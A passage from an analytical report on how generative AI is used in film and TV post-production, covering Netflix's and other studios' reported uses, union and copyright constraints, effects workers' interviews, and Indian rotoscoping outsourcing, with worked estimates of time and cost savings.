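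| Regenerating the mouth | Usually the actor's session, mixing and dialogue editing | Reshoots and manual effects work on mouths |

Restoration will probably remove sessions for small parts first. Suppose it has an 80% chance of rescuing each bad line, independently of the others. An actor with one bad line would have an 80% chance of avoiding a session, but an actor with ten would have only an 11% chance, because the actor must return if even one line fails. ADR mixers would lose many short bookings but keep most of the longer ones. The dialogue editor might spend less time fitting new recordings and more time checking restored ones.

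Voice conversion can move work from one performer to another. In its advertising, Respeecher urges producers to "skip the re-record" and stop bringing busy actors back for tiny changes, and it offers its own voice actors as source speakers. When a producer uses one, the star loses a session and the voice actor, who is probably cheaper, gains some work. On *The Brutalist*, the film's editor supplied the source voice, so the work did not go to a Hungarian-speaking actor.

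Background-voice groups, the small groups of performers who record crowd chatter and minor off-screen lines, look more exposed to replacement than leading actors. Audiences rarely know their voices, so a producer doesn't need to copy a specific person. One performer could supply several voices through conversion, or a text-based generator could supply all of them. Consent rules for replicas don't protect these performers if the generated voice resembles no identifiable person. The 2026 contract does require producers to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer in a human role, but it is not obvious that this would cover the murmur of a restaurant crowd.

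Regenerating mouths could even increase the demand for ADR. Hall told Walden that he averaged about 100 changed lines on each of the 15 films he edited. The ADR mixer Jeff Gomillion estimated only 30 or 40 replacement lines for a talkative film, although Hall's figure may include changes made with existing takes. Directors have often avoided changing a line in close-up because the actor's lips wouldn't match the new words. If software can fix the lips, directors may rewrite more lines, and under Flawless's standard procedure an actor has to record each newly written line. But a studio that combined regenerated mouths with generated speech would not need the actor or the ADR mixer for those lines.

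## What studios report from real productions

Studios have evidence that the controlled tests don't provide: results on real plates, supervisors' decisions to accept or reject each shot, and records of what the work cost. They publish very little of it, and most of what is public comes from executives speaking to investors or at conferences. Netflix has disclosed more than its rivals.

### Netflix, from one sequence to 300 titles

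Netflix's first prominent example was *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science-fiction series. In July 2025, Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that artists had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires, and that the result appeared in the finished series. He said they had completed the sequence ten times faster than conventional methods would have allowed, according to Lang (2026) in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*. The *Earnings call transcript* (2025) also records the hope that AI would make films and series "better, not just cheaper".

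Eyeline, a Netflix subsidiary, worked on the effects for *The Eternaut*. In October 2025 TheWrap reported that Netflix was merging Eyeline, then a research lab, with the effects company Scanline. Netflix benefits immediately when Eyeline saves hours on one of its series, without waiting for the next round of bidding to lower the price.

In March 2026 Netflix bought InterPositive, actor and director Ben Affleck's film-technology company. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) gives a reported price of up to $600 million. On Netflix's *FQ1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Spencer Neumann said the purchase was part of the $275 million in deal-related costs in the company's forecast for the year. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because a buyer doesn't normally book the whole price of a company as one year's costs.

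InterPositive adapts a model to a single production's footage. Artists can then use it to remove wires, relight or reframe shots, and supply shots the crew never filmed. A general video generator has learned what shop windows usually look like, but a model adapted to the crime drama has also processed other takes of this window, perhaps including some without the crew member's reflection.

One common way to adapt a large model, which may not be InterPositive's, leaves the original weights W unchanged and trains a small correction to them:

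adapted weights = W + B × A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the correction has only 131,072 numbers to train, less than 1% as many. Training on one film's footage changes only these numbers, so the model can pick up the look of the sets and lenses while keeping most of what it had learned about brick and glass. The method should help most when another take recorded the missing background. If something hid the same piece of wall in every take, the model still has to generate that piece without any footage of it.

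Such a tool could matter a good deal for junior artists because it covers several neighbouring tasks. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, software saves the most checking time when it can run several steps in a row. But Gerut reports that Sarandos still described InterPositive's results as "early days" in July 2026, so the purchase is better evidence of Netflix's plans than of hours saved.

That month Netflix (2026) told shareholders that productions had used generative AI on roughly 300 of its titles so far that year, with the largest share of the work in post-production. It named three: *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and the American documentary series *The American Experiment*. Their artists had used the tools for enhanced crowds, historical battles and establishing shots (wide views that introduce a place).

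None of these examples is cleanup, rotoscoping or dialogue replacement. They all add something to the picture, which is easier to promote to investors than removing a wire. The other titles may include plenty of cleanup, but Netflix gave no breakdown by task.

The publicly reported count does not seem to have risen since. At the Busan film festival in October, Sung Q Lee, who oversees Netflix productions in the Asia-Pacific region, again said "about 300". The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* describes this as a total for the past few years, whereas Netflix's letter gives it for 2026 alone. The letter is the more reliable source, and Lee was probably repeating its number. He said the uses included visual effects, planning scenes, designing sets and editing.

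### What a count of titles can hide

A title counts toward the 300 whether its makers used AI on one shot or hundreds. It may also count if a designer generated concept art but no AI-generated material appeared on screen, since Netflix included work "from concept and pre-visualization through post and delivery".

A simple calculation shows how little use it takes to produce a high count. Suppose a title has n shots and artists use AI on each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

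chance that the title counts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a title has 500 shots and each has a 0.5% chance of using AI, there is a 92% chance that at least one does. Nearly every title would then count as using AI, even though only one shot in 200 did. If artists used AI ten times as often, the share of titles could rise only from 92% to 100%. A count of titles therefore becomes uninformative just as AI use might start to affect employment. For example, 300 titles could contain 300 AI shots or 60,000, depending on whether each title has one or 200.

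Netflix also didn't say how many titles it was working on, so outsiders can't convert the 300 into a percentage. But the figure does show that Netflix was no longer confining the technology to a handful of experiments.

A list of productions that used generative AI is much weaker evidence about how many people use it, because one compositor can put a title on the list while a hundred colleagues work as before. At the View Conference in Turin in October 2026, speakers insisted that everyone in animation already used generative AI, whether they admitted it or not. Lang (2026), in *View Conference's AI Sales Pitches Were Exhausting*, disputes this and reports that a session called "Every Pixel Will Be Generated" did not match what people at the conference told him in private. The session's speakers came from the chip company Nvidia and the video-AI company Runway, which both profit if the prediction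 comes true. Lang's conversations over dinner are not a survey, but they are consistent with many productions having a few users each.

### Twice as fast, at half the cost

Netflix's most specific claim is about 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage" in *The American Experiment*, a five-part series about the United States. In TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year* (2026), Sarandos says that those minutes "were produced twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options".

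Seventeen minutes is a lot of effects work, since at 24 frames a second it comes to 24,480 frames, or 170 shots if each lasts six seconds like the stunt shot. It is less clear what the "previous options" were. The producers could have filmed hundreds of extras in costume, or hired an effects company to build a digital crowd by hand. If AI replaced the filming, the savings came mostly from extras, costume makers and the film crew, but if it replaced the handmade digital crowd, they came from effects artists. "AI-enhanced" is also vague, because it could describe a fully generated street or a filmed one with some people added in the background.

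"Twice as fast" could mean half the calendar time or half the working hours. Doubling a team from 20 people to 40 could cut a job from four weeks to two, but the job would still take 80 person-weeks of labour. Labour makes up most of the cost of effects, so the halved cost suggests that hours fell too, although cheaper labour could explain part of the saving.

The tenfold speed-up on *The Eternaut* relies on an estimate of how long conventional methods would have taken, because nobody produced the building collapse both ways. Netflix also chose which sequence to discuss, and the best result from many attempts can look impressive even if the tool is useless on average.

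To see how large this effect could be, suppose that a tool makes no difference to a typical sequence, but that luck and the nature of the shots vary the speed, so that about two thirds of sequences take between half and twice the normal time. If the variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of 20 sequences would typically finish about three and a half times as fast as normal, and a studio could truthfully announce that figure. But the chance that any of the 20 would be ten times as fast is below 1%, so on these assumptions, selection alone is unlikely to explain the result for *The Eternaut*. The tools probably saved a great deal of time on that sequence, though they wouldn't save as much on most others.

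The reported speed-up at Netflix was tenfold for one sequence but only twofold for a later 17 minutes of footage. The tasks and baselines differ, so these figures don't show that the speed-up declined, but the twofold figure is the more useful guide to what a whole production might expect. It is also close to the consistent doubling in speed that Foundry measured for its rotoscoping plugin, although that was a timed comparison of a different task.

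If the building collapse made up 5% of the effects work on *The Eternaut*, finishing it in a tenth of the hours would have cut the total effects hours by only 4.5%.

### Shots that would have been left out

Sarandos also argues that the tools add work to films. He said that in "many of the cases" productions would have left out the key shots without them, because they couldn't have afforded the shots or finished them in time. In its letter, published the same day, Netflix claimed only that this had happened "in some cases".

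The distinction matters because a shot cannot be both a saving and an addition. If the production would have made it anyway, AI cut the spending on it by half. If the production would have dropped it, spending on that shot rose from nothing to half the old price. Let q be the share of the AI footage that the production would otherwise have made by conventional methods, at a cost of 1 per minute. For the 17 minutes of *The American Experiment*:

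spending without AI = 17 × q

spending with AI = 17 × 0.5 = 8.5

Spending rises if q, the share of the minutes that the producers would have made without AI, is below one half. If they would have made only five of the minutes, they spent 70% more on these scenes than they would have without AI. If they would have made 12, they spent 29% less. On *The Eternaut*, assuming that cost fell as much as time, the threshold is 10%. The bigger the speed-up, the larger the share of footage that must be additional before artists gain work.

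For large historical scenes, the claim is believable, because few documentaries can afford to stage an 18th-century battle. But without one, the director might have hired a dozen re-enactors, commissioned drawings or filmed paintings in a museum, each of which would have given somebody work. It will also become harder to judge what would have been filmed without AI. Once writers know that crowds are cheap, they will put more of them in their scripts, and nobody will be able to say which ones an older budget would have ruled out.

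Cleanup is different because most of it isn't optional. A production must remove a visible safety wire whatever that costs, so q is close to 1 and nearly every hour saved is an hour less work for artists. Shot repair falls in between, because an editor who can't fix a badly lit shot may cut it, use another take or ask for a reshoot. So Sarandos's argument is strongest for the spectacular scenes he described and weakest for the routine work that employs many junior artists.

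Cheaper shots could still support jobs elsewhere. Sarandos told investors that the savings "will likely be reinvested into more content", according to Gerut. He forecast in Netflix's *FQ2 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026) that content expense would rise by about 10% in 2026, compared with an average of 8% over the previous five years. However, that budget also pays for baseball, boxing and video podcasts, which need few effects, and live programming takes just over 5% of it. The savings will return to effects artists only if Netflix spends them on more films and series that use effects. *Netflix Warns of Disappointing Q4 Revenue As Growth Questions Remain* (Manfredi, 2026) puts Netflix's October 2026 layoffs at 6% of its workforce, but these need separate treatment because the company's own headcount is a poor guide to effects work.

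### How Eyeline divides the work between models and artists

According to the Russian film site Фильм Про's *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, Eyeline vice president Mohsen Mousavi said in Turin in October 2026 that generative models can do 60–70% of the work, but that the last 30% is what matters in film. Mousavi, who worked on the finale of *Game of Thrones*, said the artists' real work starts with keeping faces and other details stable between frames, reaching the necessary resolution and giving the director full control.

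Mousavi's figure of 60–70% describes how close the models get to a finished shot, not the share of hours they save. The easy part of a shot may never have taken most of the time. If the part that models now handle used to take 40% of the artists' hours, and choosing between versions and correcting them adds back 10%, the saving is 30%. It could even be zero if the generated picture is so hard to adjust that an artist has to start again.

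For most shots, Eyeline starts with actors' performances rather than a written description, and artists then use AI to change the location, crowd, lighting or even camera position. Mousavi calls this "hybrid production". For *Brasil 70*, a drama about the 1970 World Cup, Eyeline combined filmed people, conventional computer graphics and generative techniques to fill stadiums with crowds that react emotionally. Mousavi said this would have been extremely difficult with traditional methods on the production's budget. His account gives some first-hand support to the claim about omitted shots, though he works for the company that made the crowd shots.

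Other parts of his account suggest that work may move between departments. Actors can perform on sparse sets under flat light, and artists add the detailed surroundings and highlights later. Eyeline also demonstrated a system that captures a scene in three dimensions in one place, without green screens, and transfers it to another. A production that films this way needs fewer set builders and less lighting on the day but leaves more decisions to post-production, so some of the film crew's hours could shift to effects artists. Rotoscoping may not gain work, though, because a system that records the position of everything in a scene can separate an actor from the wall largely by distance.

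Water is one example of what makes control difficult, because generative models still handle it unpredictably, Mousavi said. An effects artist often needs water to behave in a way that real water wouldn't, such as a wave that pauses before it hits the hero. Eyeline wants artists to be able to set the thickness, speed and foam at chosen frames, much as a roto artist corrects a shape at key frames. The studio develops its own models and has built a rig of 40 digital cinema cameras to collect data for them, which few independent effects companies could afford to do.

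### Netflix's rules for productions

Netflix published guidance for its production partners in August 2025, under the title *Using Generative AI in Content Production*. It asks them to tell Netflix about any planned use and to check five conditions:

- The output does not reproduce identifiable features of copyrighted material that the production doesn't own.
- The tool does not store, reuse or train on the production's material.
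- Where possible, the tool runs in a secure business environment.
- The generated material is temporary and stays out of the final deliverables, the files that the production hands over for release.
- Nobody uses the tool to replace or create performances, or to do work covered by a union contract, without consent.

If all five hold, telling the Netflix contact may be enough. If any is in doubt, the production has to ask first, and it needs written approval for anything involving final deliverables, a performer's likeness, personal data or another owner's intellectual property. Netflix also warns against generated material that viewers could mistake for real events or statements. This is a particular concern for documentaries, though viewers are unlikely to mistake a generated crowd around George Washington for real footage.

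Under these rules, an editor could use an approved tool to remove the wire from the stunt shot and see whether the scene works. Using the result in the released episode would require written approval, however small the repair. If every shot needed separate approval, an artist who can paint out a wire in an afternoon wouldn't wait a week for permission to do it with AI in ten minutes. A production would presumably seek approval for a tool and a type of task together, which would favour large jobs and tools Netflix already knows, including its own.

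Netflix should also have records from the approvals showing which productions put generated images on screen. A count of those productions would be much more informative than the figure of 300, and a count of approved shots would be better still.

### Amazon and other studios

Amazon is doing similar work but has disclosed less about it. In February 2026 Reuters reported that Amazon MGM Studios had set up a small group called AI Studio under the executive Albert Cheng. It planned to start a closed beta of its tools with invited filmmakers in March and expected to have results to share by May. The group was working on problems similar to those Mousavi described, such as keeping a character consistent from shot to shot and giving directors finer control than consumer software offers.

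It is unclear whether Amazon published the promised results. Because the test was closed, outsiders can learn only what the company releases. Useful results would include how many shots the filmmakers attempted, how many they kept and how many hours they spent on corrections.

Cheng pointed to *House of David*, a biblical drama on Prime Video, as an example of what the tools could do. Its director, Jon Erwin, combined filmed actors with generated images to enlarge battle scenes. Wired reported in 2025 that the second season contained more than 350 AI shots, up from about 70 in the first. This increase is more informative than a count of titles because it suggests the filmmakers were satisfied enough with the first results to expand their use of the tools. But it doesn't show how many of those shots artists would otherwise have made by hand, or how long each one took.

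Lionsgate started earlier, in September 2024, when it let Runway train a custom model on its library of films and series. Its vice chairman, Michael Burns, told the Wall Street Journal that he expected to save "millions and millions of dollars", but he made that prediction before there were results to report. The plan resembles InterPositive's, but with one model for a whole library instead of one for each production. Actors, writers and others may have claims over how a studio uses their work, even when the studio owns the library.

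Outside the American studios, the Korean director Kang Yun-sung calculated that AI would reduce the cost of his coming film *The Gulf of Aden* by around 40%, according to The A.V. Club. He made the calculation to finance the film, and said that part of the reduction came from a simpler and shorter shoot. If effects had been 25% of the original budget, eliminating their cost entirely would still have left 15 percentage points of the reduction to come from elsewhere. His estimate is therefore better evidence of what AI might save on a film planned around it from the beginning than of what a cleanup tool would save on a normal production.

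The claims are difficult to compare because each comes with a different measure:

| Production | Reported use | Reported result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Eternaut* | A collapsing building | Ten times faster | Estimated time for conventional work |
| *The American Experiment* | 17 minutes of enhanced footage | Twice as fast, half the cost | Unspecified "previous options" |
| *Brasil 70* | Stadium crowds | Possible within the budget | Mousavi's view of traditional methods |
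| *House of David*, season 2 | Battles and other scenes | More than 350 shots | About 70 shots in season 1 |
| *The Gulf of Aden* | Effects and a simpler shoot | About 40% cheaper | The director's own calculation |

No row gives the hours that artists spent, and none covers ordinary wire removal or rotoscoping. Independent effects companies know those hours but have good reason to keep them private, because clients who learned that a company now made mattes in half the time would expect its next bid to be lower. Studios have the opposite incentive with investors, who like to hear about lower costs. Public statements therefore probably overrepresent successful, visible uses by studios and underrepresent routine uses by their suppliers.

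### Copyright

Studios use generative AI and also own films that developers may have used to train it. According to McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production*, several studios object to models and public video generators that they say were trained illegally on their work. Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025. A studio that makes this argument in court has a reason to avoid releasing a film made with a similar model.

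Adapting a model to a production's own footage only partly solves the problem, because the correction B × A is added to original weights that an outside developer trained. If a court found that the original training was unlawful, using the production's own footage for the adaptation would not make it lawful.

The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that written prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of what a model generates, but that using AI as a tool does not remove protection from the human contribution. If a model rebuilt some bricks behind a wire in the stunt shot, the studio would keep its rights in the filmed performance. It might have no copyright in the bricks, but they are unlikely to be worth copying. A fully generated city that appears in every episode of a series is far more valuable, and a rival might be free to copy parts of it.

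Copyright therefore restricts cleanup less than the creation of new characters and places. The main risk in a small repair is that the model adds a recognisable poster or logo, which an artist can see and remove. This is one reason to expect AI to spread faster in routine cleanup than Netflix's more spectacular examples suggest.

### Data security

Studios impose strict security on effects companies because an unreleased film is valuable to pirates and to anyone who wants to spoil the ending. Some artists work on computers without internet access, so they can't use a web service even if it does the task perfectly. Getting permission to upload the stunt shot may take longer than painting out the wire. The upload itself would take ten minutes on an ordinary fast connection of 100 megabits a second, since the shot takes up about 7 gigabytes in ultra-high definition at 16 bits per colour channel.

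An effects company can avoid uploading footage by running an openly available model, such as Wan, on its own machines. But it then takes on copyright risk, because the developers of open models often disclose little about their training data. A commercial service might offer a model trained on licensed data and legal protection, but require the company to upload its footage. Large studios can avoid this tradeoff by building or buying their own tools, as Netflix has done, but a rotoscoping subcontractor that bids a few dollars per frame can't afford to. The companies that depend most on routine tasks may therefore be among the last to get approved tools.

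That delay could protect their workers for a while. It could also lead studios to take the work back if they can run an approved tool in-house for less than a subcontractor charges.

### Crew-union terms

IATSE, the main union for film crews in the United States and Canada, set out its principles on AI in 2023. Duke University summarises them as accepting AI as a tool for members as long as it doesn't cost them their jobs. These principles don't bind employers, so IATSE's contract with the major studios matters more. The contract, which runs from August 2024 to July 2027, lets employers require crew members to use AI, but not to write prompts in a way that displaces another employee it covers. It also provides for training and protects employees from legal liability when they use AI as instructed.

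The rule about prompts leaves studios a good deal of room to cut jobs. Suppose a sound department has three dialogue editors and restoration software makes one of them unnecessary. If the studio dismisses one editor and orders the other two to run the software, the union has a case. If the studio waits until the production ends and hires only two editors for the next one, the union will find it much harder to show that anyone was displaced. Most film work is temporary, so the second situation will be more common.

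The contract has a larger gap in coverage. It applies to editors and sound staff on union productions, but most artists at effects companies have no union agreement, and no American contract covers a roto artist in Mumbai. Duke University also points out that intellectual property law doesn't protect all crew members equally, because not all production work creates new property. A costume designer can point to an original design, but an artist who traces a matte is following the outline of somebody else's performance and has little to license or withhold.

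Union terms are likely to slow automation more in dialogue editing than in rotoscoping, even though rotoscoping tools are more mature. An actor's right to refuse a digital replica indirectly helps dialogue workers somewhat, because the production then has to go back to an ADR session. Nobody has to consent before software traces an actor's outline or removes a support wire from a shot.

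## What effects workers and outsourcing companies say

Most artists who trace mattes have no union contract to slow the adoption of the new tools, but they can describe how much of their working day has changed. *The limits of disruption*, published in July 2026 by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, is one of the most detailed academic accounts. The four researchers, at universities in Auckland and Melbourne, interviewed 12 effects workers and compared their answers with 26 news articles about AI in visual effects.

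### Twelve interviews and 26 articles

All 12 interviewees had credits on Hollywood productions and between one and more than 25 years of experience. Two were juniors, four were mid-level artists, five were senior (one of them owned a studio) and one was a supervisor. The researchers had difficulty recruiting because many of the people they approached were frustrated with the industry and felt this would bias their answers. The news articles date from January to June 2025. The interviews are undated, but the university's ethics committee approved them in March 2024.

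The researchers used thematic analysis, labelling passages of text and grouping the labels into patterns. They merged 29 labels into seven provisional themes, then settled on three: hype, the effect of efficiency on employment, and how people actually use AI.

The theme of hype covers the gap between what executives told reporters and artists' daily work. Lala Gavgavian of Digital Domain, a large effects company, said that AI was already making progress in automating rotoscoping. Isabelle, a senior freelancer (all participants' names are pseudonyms), agreed that software could get an artist about 75% of the way there. But the junior artist Tobias said, "I look at my day and I'm still rotoing", and the other junior, Marcus, said much the same. He had tried to learn AI tools and doubted that they were worth his time.

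Two juniors are too few to show how common this is. If half of the world's junior artists had stopped rotoscoping, two picked at random would still both be doing it a quarter of the time. Interviews with employed juniors also miss those who were never hired. Interviews are much better at showing how a company divides work, because one person who has seen a task move between departments can describe how it happened.

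The executives in the news articles predicted lower costs and more films. Christopher Nichols of the software company Chaos expected fewer artists per project but more projects. The people Narayan and colleagues interviewed agreed that AI saved time on some tasks, but doubted that it could replace artists, partly because clients give vague instructions. Maya, a mid-level artist, gave the example of a client who asks for a shot to be "cooler but warmer". Vague instructions protect artists less than this suggests, because an artist who can generate 20 versions of a shot can let the client point to the right one instead of working out what the client means.

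### Why artists used AI for ideas and kept it out of the finished shot

Participants found generative AI useful for early designs and prototypes because a concept image only has to persuade someone. Nobody needs to change one part of it while keeping the rest the same, or match it to the next shot, and little is lost if the idea is rejected.

Julian, the studio owner, said that AI-generated work had helped win a client's initial approval, but to turn the design into a shot, his artists had to rebuild everything in standard 3D software, which "created more work downstream". Artists also have to build 3D models from hand-drawn concepts, so the extra work probably came from matching details that looked finished in the AI-generated image but made no sense in three dimensions.

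Julian got more out of AI as a technical adviser. He described a shot that his team could build either with flat pictures placed at different depths or with a full computer-generated set. He talked through the options with an AI model to test the logic before pulling an artist off another job. In another case, distant buildings in a computer-generated city looked soft, and a supervisor used the model to help rule out possible causes one at a time. A count of AI shots would miss this use because no AI-generated imagery appears on screen. It also helps supervisors much more than it helps people who trace mattes.

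The main complaint about using generative AI for finished shots was lack of control. Conventional effects shots consist of layers that an artist can change separately. Vincent, a mid-level freelancer, said that if a generated sky looks good but the middle distance is wrong, he has to generate the whole picture again and hope it comes out right.

Suppose a picture has five elements and each comes out acceptable 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the artist has to regenerate everything together, all five are acceptable in only 17% of attempts, so the job takes about six attempts on average. If the artist can keep the good elements and regenerate only the bad ones, each element takes about 1.4 attempts on average.

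In an earlier manuscript of the article, Narayan, Nairn and colleagues also stressed that an effects company needs the same inputs to produce the same output every time, because artists in several departments revise a shot over months. This objection is only partly right, because a generator can repeat an output if it starts from the same random numbers. Artists also need a small change in the instructions to cause only a small change in the picture, and generators are much less reliable at that.

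According to the manuscript, file formats are another obstacle. Effects companies normally use OpenEXR files, which can record brightness far above what a screen shows as white. Suppose the sun glints off the shop window at a brightness of 8, where white is 1. If a colourist darkens the shot to a quarter of its brightness, the glint falls to 2 and still looks white. A generator that produces ordinary 8-bit pictures caps the glint at 1, so the same adjustment lowers it to 0.25 and turns it grey.

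Confidentiality was another major restriction on using AI. Julian banned his staff from putting clients' material into public models, and the freelancer Elena used open-source tools on her own computer. A freelancer who breaks a studio's rule on AI could lose the client, so some artists probably avoid tools that would save them time.

### Which findings the productions of 2026 have overtaken

Narayan, Caillard and the same two colleagues had heard similar doubts in an earlier study, *Artificial imagination*. Nearly all of the nine experienced effects artists who gave their views in 2023 said the tools weren't ready for production, according to *AI and visual effects*, a summary by the university AUT.

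The finding that generative AI rarely appears in finished shots was soon out of date. In July 2025, a month after the last of the 26 articles, Netflix announced that it had used generative AI for the collapsing building in *The Eternaut*, and the second season of *House of David* had more than 350 AI shots. A caption in *The Evolving Coexistence of Man, Machine and the Art of VFX* (Hogg, 2026) still stated in January 2026 that AI had not moved beyond affecting concept work.

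Even earlier, artists had made finished shots with machine-learning tools they trained for a single task. Follows (2026), in *To what extent is AI being used in movies and TV today?*, looked for named films that had used AI for some of the work. For *Dune: Part Two* (2024), the effects team had to turn characters' eyes blue in about 1,000 shots. They trained CopyCat, a small neural network inside Foundry's program Nuke, on a few example frames. Foundry reported that 40% of the eye shots needed no manual touch-up. Artists still had to correct the other 600 or so, though presumably many of the corrections were small.

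Some companies have also dealt with the technical objections. In *Generative AI in Feature Film VFX* (March 2026), a film compositor writing as SKY_VFX described a system that runs on computers with no internet connection. The studio trained its models on the film's own approved artwork and set photographs. A compositor selects a region of the picture inside Nuke, and the system returns OpenEXR frames that fit the rest of the shot. The system avoids the problems with confidentiality and file formats, and the artist can regenerate one region without changing the others.

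Framestore has built its own platform, Futon, for the same purpose. Theo Jones, Framestore's creative director of AI, says in the company's *The Howler on AI in the VFX Toolkit* (2026) that a central aim was to give artists enough control to respond to clients' feedback. That supports the participants' complaint, since Framestore wouldn't have needed to make this a central aim if ordinary generators already provided that control. In October 2026, Mohsen Mousavi of Eyeline was still calling the last 30% of a shot the part that matters.

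The finding about confidentiality has held up best, because these newer systems are closed too. It is harder to say whether Tobias and Marcus still rotoscope by hand. Foundry released SmartRoto the same month the article appeared, and a tool takes time to spread to companies that buy software one project at a time.

### Hours saved and work moved

SKY_VFX gives one of the few figures for rotoscoping on a real film. On dense crowds and complicated clothing, AI cut the total time by roughly 40%, although artists still cleaned up the hardest frames by hand. At that rate, an artist finishes about 1.67 times as many shots in the same hours, which is somewhat below the doubling in Foundry's timed comparison, as we might expect on difficult shots.

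The effect on distant backgrounds was larger. A compositor who wanted a different skyline used to send a request to the matte painters, who create painted or photographic backgrounds, and spend days exchanging revisions with them. With the new system, the compositor could generate 12 versions and agree on a direction with the director the same day. This moves a task from the matte painter to the compositor, though it does not necessarily eliminate either job.

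SKY_VFX names neither the film nor the company, so outsiders can't check the figures. The compositor also benefits professionally from being known as able to use these tools. But the post is specific about what still takes the most skill and time, including complex foregrounds and historically accurate details, which someone writing an advertisement would probably have left out.

Some of the time that AI saves goes into more ambitious work. In *Compositing in the Age of AI-Enabled VFX*, Mazerolle (2026) reports that the effects artist Freddy Chavez Olmos used the relighting program SwitchLight on the television series *Superman & Lois*. The program sped up relighting and let compositors add lighting effects that would otherwise have taken too long or cost too much. Mazerolle works for Foundry, which sponsored the article, and he does not say how many hours the program saved. He also reports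 Olmos's warning that clients can overestimate what AI can do.

That misjudgement can cost artists money. *PrevizWhiz* (2026) describes an AI tool for planning scenes before filming and reports what people in the industry said about it. One participant imagined a backer reasoning that if one or two people could now do the job with AI, the film should cost less. An artist who bids on that basis and then spends days on corrections isn't paid for those days.

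Clients can also decide whether an artist works with AI at all. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), a 3D artist who did not use image generators still had to build on AI-generated images sent by clients. An illustrator in the same study had tried the tools for still images and short animations and never got a usable result. *Map2Video* (2025) surveyed only filmmakers who had already adopted AI, so it left out anyone who had tried it and given up. Most of those surveyed still agreed that a coherent, high-quality result takes many attempts and a lot of manual correction.

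### India's rotoscoping companies

Joseph Bell, who writes the *Visual Effects & Animation World Atlas*, a survey of the industry's workforce, estimated in April 2026 that more than 90% of Hollywood's rotoscoping takes place in India. He gave the figure to the news site Rest of World, and The Express Tribune's *Between a bot and a hard place* carries a version of the report. It is unclear from that version whether the 90% refers to hours, shots or spending. If Indian artists work 90% of the hours at a quarter of the hourly cost elsewhere, they receive about 69% of the money. By any of these measures, though, most of the rotoscoping jobs that AI could eliminate are in India.

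Bell expected AI to take over this work sooner rather than later, but said it "hasn't swept away those jobs yet". He also thought AI would create jobs, though perhaps different and fewer ones.

Low wages may be one reason why the jobs have lasted. For example, a tool that saves 40% of a roto artist's time would save $24,000 a year on a $60,000 salary but only $2,400 on a $6,000 salary. A licence that costs $3,000 a year would then be worth buying in London but not in Chennai. This protection weakens as the tools get cheaper, and it disappears if the client runs the tool itself.

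The features that made rotoscoping easy to send abroad also make it easy to automate. Hitesh Shah, founder of the outsourcing company BOT VFX, told VFX Voice that the work suited India because a client could write down what was needed and get the finished work back within days, without much creative collaboration. A client can give the same instructions to software and get the matte back in minutes. BOT VFX grew from six people in 2008 to 745 in 2024. Larger effects companies such as Wētā FX and Rodeo FX send it rotoscoping, cleanup and camera tracking.

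Sudhir Reddy, who runs Digital Domain's effects business, expects AI to significantly hurt Indian outsourcing companies in these tasks. Shah's company, BOT VFX, is among several that have expanded into compositing and building computer-generated objects. This could keep a company in business while its roto artists still lose their jobs, since it might hire trained compositors instead. BOT VFX would also be moving into work that its own clients do.

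### Prices, hiring and retraining

Company heads differ widely on how business is going. In AnimationXpress' *Indian VFX industry in 2025*, Anand Bhanushali of philmCGI, a company with about 120 artists, said that margins were negligible and most Indian studios were in survival mode. He was investing in AI to lower the cost of his services and expected results in 2026–27. His account deserves some weight because an owner has little to gain from telling clients that his industry is struggling.

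Thin margins leave these companies little choice about adopting AI. Suppose a company charges $100 for a shot that costs it $95 to make. If a rival uses AI to offer the same shot for $90, the company has to cut its costs by more than 5% to make any profit at that price.

Bejoy Arputharaj of Phantom Media Group was much more optimistic. His group of more than 700 employees said that AI had improved its efficiency by 15–20%, particularly in creating computer-generated objects, replacing faces and doing repetitive work. If that figure means output per hour and applies to all employees, the group could make 15–20% more shots with the same staff, or the same number with about 90 to 120 fewer people. Arputharaj expected growth in every region, but he had just merged several companies into one brand, which gave him a reason not to tell a trade magazine that he might need fewer artists.

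Kiran Prasad of Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), which has roughly 400 people in Mumbai, expected more job opportunities in 2026 and more spending on AI training. ILM's Mumbai office works on complete shots for its parent company, so it can expand while the subcontractors shrink. The same could happen with Netflix, which opened an Eyeline office in Hyderabad for generative effects in March 2026. According to The Express Tribune, Netflix has not said whether outside companies in India will get access to InterPositive's tools. Counting only Netflix's own staff in Hyderabad would show AI creating jobs but omit any losses at those companies.

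Individual artists described smaller changes. In *VFX artists bring Hollywood dreams to life* (2025), an artist named Iyer predicted that jobs would go once AI fully entered the industry. He had already begun making title montages with the image generator Midjourney instead of hiring someone, so another artist lost a commission, though no company announced a layoff. His colleague Tiwari said that AI was replacing some basic tasks and shortening schedules, but that the work still needed a compositor's eye.

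Only four months later, Jain (2026) reported in *AI Inside The Animation & VFX Pipeline*, from a conference in Bengaluru, that AI was now at the core of production. This account probably differs because Jain was reporting the views of industry leaders, though the industry may have changed quickly over the winter. Industry leaders want investors and clients to see them as modern, while artists who do the work by hand have reason to stress how much of it still needs a person.

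### Will cheaper effects bring the work back?

In Rest of World's report, some industry experts argue that Netflix and its competitors will spend their savings on more productions, which would create new work. Kimberly Owczarski, who teaches film and television at Texas Christian University, finds this unlikely because the number of films and series has been falling worldwide.

Her objection is a good reason to doubt that the industry will grow soon. It doesn't show whether lower prices raise demand, because the number of productions can fall for other reasons, such as the 2023 strikes, and might have fallen further if effects had become more expensive. Even if the optimistic prediction is right, roto artists may still lose work, because their hours can fall while the industry as a whole grows.

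### How juniors would learn

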